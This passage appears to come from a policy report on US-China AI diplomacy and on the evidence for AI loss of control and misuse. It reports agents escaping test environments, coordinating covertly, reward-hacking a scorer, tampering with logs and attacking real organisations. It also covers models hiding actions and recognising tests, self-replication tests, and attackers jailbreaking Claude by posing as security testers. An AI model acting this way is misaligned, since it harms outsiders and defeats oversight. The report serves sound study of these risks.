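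Xi's word for control, 管控, is also broad. It combines managing with controlling, and Chinese officials use it for ordinary administrative supervision, so people could keep AI under 管控 through licences and inspections as well as off-switches. This fits the Global AI Governance Initiative, under which developers must ensure human control throughout their work.

### The name "super intelligence"

Trump had renamed AI at the UN two days before the summit. According to the White House, he and Xi agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not quite confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", as The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports, but it kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself. Xi's interpreters also kept using the old term, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ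 αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*.

The new name makes American texts harder to interpret. Academics have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not exist yet, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in almost every field. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected to the change for this reason. A researcher may take "risks related to SI" to mean loss of control to a vastly superior machine, but in the fact sheet the phrase also covers fraud committed with chatbots.

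### The channel for incidents

Bessent argued for the channel because, "just like with any cross-border activity", it was important for the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. Either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

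The channel could be most useful in a loss of control, or an incident that might become one. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese developer's test environment and started breaking into American banks, it would look to American officials like an attack by the Chinese state. If Chinese officials called within the hour, explained what had happened and described how to block the agent, the Americans could focus on stopping it instead of considering retaliation. They would still have to believe the explanation, since a state that had ordered the attack could make the same call.

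The channel is less promising for misuse, because Beijing may not know about a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and so could not warn anyone. The victims would probably find out first. Their government could use the channel to complain, as President Obama did in 2016 when he used a line originally set up for nuclear crises to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But complaining about the other side's conduct requires a different procedure from warning about one's own models, and the governments have described only warnings.

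The arrangement also covers only two countries. If the escaped agent attacked banks in Brazil as well, the Brazilians would depend on one of the two governments to tell them.

War on the Rocks classifies the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. It notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

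### Bessent's account of the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

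This wording is much closer to Xi's than anything in the September fact sheet. Like Xi's remark about human control, it applies to the technology in general. It also connects human control with testing, which gives officials something practical to compare. If each country's testers explained how they check whether a model hides its actions from a monitor, both countries could improve their tests without revealing how their best models work.

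The same exchange on misuse would be riskier. To test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, testers must know which steps are hard, and neither government will want to give the other a list of those steps. Testers could still share how they choose test subjects or how they compare a model's help with what a web search provides.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Korea Times had taken the fact sheet's promise of an exchange "by November" to refer to this meeting, and Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, which met the deadline if their conversation counts as an exchange. Bessent reported something else, so it is less clear whether anyone compared testing practices or settled how the alert channel would work.

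Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. Two articles quote him at length: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) and *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Neither government has set out the understanding in a written statement. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for comment on it before publication.

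Bessent described the understanding in three ways within one interview, and they are not equivalent:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

The first rule covers any decision, however small. The other two cover only major ones, and nobody has said what makes an action "major". A swarm of drones that chose its own targets in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The third concerns the launch of an operation, so a general could comply by approving an invasion and leaving every later decision to machines.

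"Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

However, the Shenzhen understanding covers conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, so it applies to many more decisions than the 2024 text. It would also help prevent the kind of war the European diplomat described, one set off by algorithms, if the people in the loop had time to think.

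Both countries' armed forces are still pursuing autonomy. On 30 September, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the use of AI and drones. A rule limited to "major" actions would leave much of that use unrestricted. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, Frudd reports, but Congress has not passed them.

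In September, Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. After Shenzhen, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". He did not name a regulation or say whether it would deal with misuse or loss of control. Reuters expected the two men to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

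### What each side counts as misuse

The United States and China agree most easily about misuse by terrorists and criminals, though they blame different people for it. Neither wants a terrorist group to use AI to design a pathogen, and neither gains when a gang shuts down a hospital's computers for ransom.

If the gang used an open-weight Chinese model to attack a hospital in Ohio, Bessent would count the model as part of the problem. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The claim is too sweeping, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. But if one accepts it, competing with China and restricting Chinese technology both protect against misuse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced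 AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.

If a gang operating from China misused AI across borders, Beijing would blame the gang and offer to cooperate against it. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". On this view, chip restrictions make misuse harder to prevent because they damage cooperation. The argument serves China's interest in getting more chips, but it has some merit, because the United States would need Chinese help to arrest the gang.

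The United States and China disagree much more about political speech. War on the Rocks notes that China also judges AI's security risks by how they affect the regime and the Communist Party. If Chinese exiles used an American chatbot to write articles against the party and spread them inside China, officials in Beijing could cite the 2023 initiative and call this interference in China's social order, while most Americans would call it free speech. If China sent a warning about the exiles through the new channel, the American official receiving it would probably see no reason to act.

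## What evidence do governments cite for loss of control?

When governments first warned about loss of control in 2023, they relied almost entirely on expert opinion. Scientists have since tested models for the skills and tendencies that loss of control would require. Since July 2026, officials have also been able to point to incidents in which AI agents under test attacked real organisations. People stopped those agents, so none of the incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control. Experts disagree about whether the incidents are early signs of it.

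### From opinion to a list of conditions

*Future risks of frontier AI*, a 2023 British government paper, says that an existential threat from future frontier AI could not be ruled out, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely. Being unable to rule out a risk is much weaker than having evidence for it.

In February 2025, Kyle admitted in his letter to Parliament that the government did not yet know the full extent of the risks from models themselves.

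In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues made active loss of control easier to test for by separating its three conditions: capabilities, propensity and deployment. They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

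### Whether models have the skills

AISI tests whether models can self-replicate, meaning copy themselves onto computers their developers do not run, because switching off the original would achieve little if copies were running elsewhere. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at AISI, divides this ability into four parts: obtaining money or computing power, copying the model's trained parameters out of the developer's systems, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 small tasks, in 20 groups, covering these parts.

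The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted one success as a pass. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts will pass about half the time. This measure is fair for a model that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the ability of one whose first failure would alert the developer.

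Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication. The models did well on many separate steps, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. A real escape would require all the steps to work together, and a model that managed each of four steps 80 per cent of the time would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

That was in early 2025, and later models are probably better at this. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes three kinds of autonomy test, which cover simplified self-replication tasks, AI research, and more basic skills that a dangerous ability would build on. The institute found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. When the UK government released the findings, its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives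 clearest picture yet* noted that early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments.

### Whether models tend to use them

A model that can copy itself may never try to. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to study what models do when they have a reason to misbehave, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly in a test on purpose. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 set-ups, which they chose to be unlike the model's training.

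OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases. After researchers trained it to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

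This is a serious problem for anyone who has to approve a model, because a low score could mean either that the model is safe or that it behaves well when it recognises a test. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Bengio said that frontier models could deceive humans and understand when people were testing them, Johnson reports. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches before leaving the company, wrote in an essay that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once customers use them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

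The 13 per cent figure is not alarming by itself either, because the researchers designed the tests to tempt the model, and many of the covert actions were minor and would do no harm in an office. The study shows that a leading model sometimes hides its actions, and that a developer can greatly reduce this without knowing exactly why the training worked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, laboratories themselves met the third condition by running agents in tests from which the agents could reach other people's computers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out.

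OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for a total of six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

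OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 of them, each in its own supposedly sealed environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

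METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The agents were probably not seeking wider control, but hundreds of them still broke into a real company's systems without anyone asking them to.

The forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that declined to join the others' plan after realising that another agent had uploaded malicious files. Copies of similar models can evidently reach different decisions about the same plan. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that a developer cannot predict the behaviour of a large group by watching one member.

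These findings call for caution, partly because OpenAI defined which dates counted as part of the incident. According to noze, the investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records are not reliable evidence of what they did. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A reader of the forum version still criticised the company for setting "extremely restrictive terms" for access.

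METR thinks investigators still need to establish whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These questions matter because a developer who does not know the cause cannot be sure they have removed it.

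### The breaches at Anthropic and AISI

Two weeks after the Hugging Face announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, some of which took place as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) also reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

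AISI then had its own incident. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Staff had run one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

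The agents went wrong in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but this is not an estimate of how often they would do so in ordinary use. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Staff also repeated a single challenge, and another might have produced none of this behaviour or much more of it. The test produced evidence about loss of control, although AISI had set it up partly to find out whether criminals could misuse the agents.

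Agents attacked the wrong targets during hacking tests at two companies and a government institute within a few months, so one developer's bad training is unlikely to explain every case. National leaders presumably had these events in mind when they wrote about recent incidents in September's Call for Control. But people had told these agents to attack something, so the incidents provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if asked to book flights.

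### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November. In it, AISI's directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. There is also no known method of fully ensuring that models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

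Their main concern was recursive self-improvement. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia gives a detailed summary of the evidence, which came from companies, independent researchers and three years of the institute's own research. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

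These figures measure how much work AI is doing, not the quality of that work. An agent can spend six days' worth of effort on experiments that a good researcher would have skipped. Anthropic has also not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

AISI's directors thought that problems could arise without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Mistakes that the checking systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. This is closer to passive loss of control than to the July attacks, since no agent has to escape or deceive anyone.

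The directors were also worried that officials would find out too late. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged in the letter that they did not know when or by how much AI progress would accelerate. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own estimates. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" to the parliamentary committee, but his staff left them out of the press release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the release, he warned of a tipping point after which AI could improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or guarantee they could control.

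### What the companies say about their own models

METR has checked some of Anthropic's claims from inside the company. It found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated that AI's contribution to research explains most of the acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed. However, METR said its estimate was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed commercially sensitive information from the published report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

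Anthropic warns in a draft prospectus for investors that its models could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information", according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that relies on a Reuters report. The warning is weak evidence that either event is likely, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus in case investors sue over one they left out. Chief executive Dario Amodei made a much stronger statement when he put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 per cent, although that figure covers misuse and other disasters as well as loss of control.

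What a company gives up because of a risk is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, WSOC-TV reports. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company competing with other developers, but a modest one for somebody who sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

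In July, 1,224 people who work at frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying there was "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories asked the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could support the letter without changing its plans.

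### Whether the incidents are precursors

None of the 2026 incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people regained control without unbearable losses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Stix and colleagues for classifying such incidents. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to stop, a "bounded" loss of control does severe damage but people can still end it, and a "strict" one does severe damage and is very hard to end. Based on what the laboratories have disclosed, the July incidents look like deviations.

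Whether these incidents are precursors to loss of control depends on what would have had to change for the outcome to be much worse. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had considerable hacking skill, they broke rules in pursuit of a score, and their environment failed to contain them. Something like all three of Bengio's conditions were therefore present, on a small scale. The agents did not show that they could keep going once people had noticed and wanted to stop them. That ability depends partly on the skills AISI measures in its replication tests, and those skills are improving.

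How quickly people detect an attack would also matter. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the source. AISI responded much faster, but the hour it reported was measured from discovery. Agents that are better at hiding their actions would leave people less time to respond, and the agents in the July attack had already tried to tamper with logs.

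Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, does not think we can learn much about existential risk from the incidents. He attributes them mainly to engineering mistakes, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). His view has considerable merit. Anthropic's tests had faulty configurations, AISI chose to leave its agents connected to the internet, and better isolation would probably have prevented most of the harm. METR's finding about the scorer also supports his view, since an agent aimed only at a high test score gains little by continuing after the test ends.

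But the explanation holds only while engineers can build environments that agents cannot escape. An engineering mistake that exposes a website to an agent now leads to a break-in, whereas in 2023 it would have had almost no consequences, because the weaker agent would have got stuck in a loop. An agent with a long-running task, such as keeping a booking service online, could also resist a shutdown that would interrupt the task, even without a desire for freedom.

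The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents will break important rules when they have the skill and opportunity, but much weaker evidence that people could not stop a more capable system.

### The October 2026 review

Uuk and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to judge the laboratory evidence. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that researchers consider relevant to loss of control. For each study, they asked whether it really measured the property, whether it covered all its important parts, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three members of the team separately rated each point as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote.

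In a hypothetical experiment, researchers tell a model in a fictional office that it will be shut down, and it copies itself to another server. The model may be trying to survive, or it may be continuing the story as the prompt seems to invite. The experiment also covers only one kind of resistance, and no real office works quite like the fictional one. If the raters found the evidence doubtful on all three points, they would call it "weakly plausible". A single rating of "insufficient" would make it "speculative", regardless of what the model did.

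| Property | Judgement by Uuk and colleagues | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | weakly plausible | the most evidence, but from artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | weakly plausible | two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation and pursuing a wrongly learned goal | weakly plausible | few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | speculative | two studies with opposite results |
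| Situational awareness | weakly implausible | the best study found evidence against it |

They summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This does not mean that they consider it unlikely, because they rated the quality and direction of the evidence and did not estimate probabilities. They also did not calculate a combined score, because nobody knows how the eight properties would work together.

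The finding that the evidence is weak is more credible because two factors should have made the evidence look stronger. Uuk and Koivula work at a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results.

Their review misses important recent evidence, however, because they stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before the Apollo and OpenAI experiment and almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Their judgement on situational awareness is probably the most out of date. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested, and o3 often wrote that it was being tested.

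The 2026 incidents also fill part of the biggest gap that Uuk and colleagues found. Uuk and colleagues rated no study highly for how well its results would apply outside the laboratory, but agents have now attacked real organisations. This makes the evidence for reward hacking and deception considerably stronger than the table suggests. It strengthens the evidence for self-preservation and replication less, because METR found that the agents were pursuing other goals.

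Another limit is that the paper covers only systems that seek power on their own, not cases where people gradually hand decisions over to AI. Its conclusion is therefore not evidence for or against the danger that AISI's directors described to Burnham.

### Preparing under uncertainty

Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing, rather than dismissal or "short-term alarm", even though the evidence is weak, because a loss of control might be irreversible and governments can improve the evidence. They want more realistic tests, independent evaluators, incident reporting, and monitoring after release. Testers should observe whether a model deceives people instead of asking it about itself. Regulators with small budgets should not divert money from risks with stronger evidence, though some tests, such as those for persuasion and replication, also help against misuse.

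The argument from severity is strong, as it was when people at Bletchley raised the possibility of a pause. Regulators may also never get evidence as good as they would like, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would have to give it a real chance of escaping. AISI's July incident shows how a realistic test can harm outsiders.

Taken too far, the same argument would justify preparing for any disaster someone can imagine. Uuk and colleagues point out that societies would run out of money, so they ask for at least some evidence first. Loss of control now meets that standard, but the evidence needed should also depend on the cost of the response. Better isolation of test environments and compulsory incident reports are easy to justify because they would be worth having even if nobody ever lost control of a system. A long halt to frontier development would be very expensive,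 and governments would need more than "weakly plausible" to defend it on evidence alone.

### How far apart the experts are

Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, is among the most worried. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. According to Infostart, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in October in calling for a body that would set standards for isolating AI models and publish reports of serious incidents. They wanted developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first and under independent supervision.

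LeCun did not sign. Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, agrees with him that human error played a large part, and thinks such mistakes are typical of an industry where people work fast and flexibly. But unlike LeCun, he concludes that such an environment is "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are". He wants AI companies to copy the aviation and nuclear industries, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. If LeCun is right about the cause, those layers would prevent most incidents of this kind, and he would have as much reason as Robinson to want them.

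## What evidence do governments cite for misuse across borders?

Governments have much better evidence of misuse in cyberattacks than in biological weapons, though no recorded attack comes close to a catastrophe. In the best-documented case, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model to spy on organisations in several countries. The most serious official warnings are based on tests of what newer models can do.

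Records of real attacks show that people have misused AI, but seldom how much difference the AI made. Capability tests measure what a model can do under set conditions, which doesn't establish whether anyone will use it that way. Trials that compare people working with and without AI come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are the rarest of the three, partly because they are slow and need many volunteers.

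### The spying campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

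The operators built software that ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected them to ordinary hacking tools. The software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Claude is trained to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also pretended to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

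A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and reported back. Once a person approved, it broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems. In one example from the report, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal.

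Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, a figure that depends on what counts as work. In the two examples, people contributed only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, but they used it to decide whether to go ahead, and they had also built the software.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

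Outsiders have reason to doubt parts of this account because they cannot check them. Anthropic named no victims and published no evidence for blaming a group backed by China. The report also did not list technical traces, such as server addresses, that would help other companies look for the same attackers. Anthropic argued that the pace of the requests, several per second, proved that the AI was working autonomously. A fast pace does show automation, but network scanners and password crackers are fast without AI. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders and used the report to recommend AI for defence.

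Still, a company gains little by announcing that spies fooled its product, and Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to Claude directly. Its description of what Claude did is therefore more credible than its claim about who the attackers were, which is hard to establish from a developer's own records.

### Which government could have stopped it

If Anthropic is right about the group, this is a clear case of cross-border misuse, with an American developer, operators working for China, and victims in several countries. The table shows the stages of the campaign.

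| Stage | Who could see it | Which government could act |
|---|---|---|
| Operators open accounts and build their software | the operators and their sponsor | China, the alleged sponsor |
| Claude receives disguised requests | Anthropic, as separate tasks that look legitimate | the United States, if it knew |
| Claude breaks into networks | victims with good monitoring | each victim's government, on its own territory |
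| Anthropic investigates and bans accounts | Anthropic | the United States, and any government that Anthropic told |
| Other teams use the stolen access | victims who know what to look for | each victim's government, or China |

No government could see the whole campaign. Anthropic mapped it over ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities it did not name. A victim with poor monitoring would have depended on a foreign company deciding to warn it.

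Banning an account stops the operators from using Claude through it, but does not remove any backdoor that Claude has created in a victim's systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems, and those teams could continue without Claude. Only the victims, or someone working with them, could shut those teams out.

Arresting the operators would probably have required China's help, which was unlikely if they were working for the Chinese state. The incident channel that the United States and China announced a year later would not have helped in that case, because American officials would have been reporting the operation to the government responsible for it.

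Because the suspect is a state, the Paris Call's wording on misuse covers the case but the Seoul ministers' wording does not.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the night of 26 November 2026, the British department that pays pensions and benefits detected a cyber incident and shut down several online services as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack, "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that it had lost customers' data, though some of the affected systems held personal information.

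After a cyberattack on the British government, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers used AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office made the weaker claim that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools.

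The weaker version fits the public evidence better. Speed alone proves little, since attackers have used automated tools for decades. The nature of the attack could be stronger evidence, for example if the logs showed an intruder reading each error message and inventing a new approach within seconds. But officials have not described anything like that or identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against mistaking their assessment for a completed forensic finding.

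They also have not explained whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the intrusion itself. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told Parliament that his department believed the attack was deliberate and malicious. If so, it was misuse, unlike the attacks that agents began without instruction in July.

There is no public evidence yet that the attack crossed a border. The government has not named a suspect or the agency that judged AI to be involved. LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack* reports that the skills minister, Jacqui Smith, said she was "not necessarily ruling anything out" when asked whether a hostile state was responsible.

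Canada made a similar claim about AI on the same day, after a breach of its export permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Governments now seem more willing to mention AI when they announce an attack, perhaps because attackers have changed how they work, or because governments are more willing to look for AI and blame it.

### The rise in ordinary attacks

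Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use frameworks such as Artex, software that lets an AI model operate conventional hacking tools, read the results and plan its next step. Developers created these frameworks so that organisations could test their own defences.

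The NCSC found attackers combining them with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Like open-weight models, resellers make misuse from abroad hard to trace, because the developer may see only the reseller.

IBTimes UK reports that some of these attacks interrupted services or gave the attackers access they could use later. But the NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This is an unusually clear official statement about marginal risk. AI mainly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

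Attackers can do much more damage in total if each attack takes less work, even if their methods stay the same. Suppose a gang has enough staff to probe 100 organisations a month, and 2 per cent of organisations have left a default password in place. The gang will find two victims a month. If AI agents let it probe 10,000 organisations a month, it will find 200.

The company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These figures show how widely the software has spread, but some of the machines presumably belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

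AI can also help attackers exploit new weaknesses. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed "zero-day" exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Defenders can prevent most attacks on default passwords by following years-old advice, but they have no patch to install when a zero-day attack begins.

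In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These totals do not show how much AI has changed cyberattacks, because they cover attacks of every kind and end just before the rise that the agency described in November.

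The agency is more confident about the future than these figures alone would justify. It says AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI to help attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable", Pylas reports. He named China and Russia among the states that increasingly use AI in their cyber operations. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

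NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which assesses the threat up to 2028, says the agency's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Their conclusions may rest on good reasons that they cannot publish. A foreign government without access to the intelligence has to trust those conclusions, which is one argument for public tests that others can examine.

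### What the newest models can do

AISI runs such tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network whose designers had deliberately left a way in. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy.

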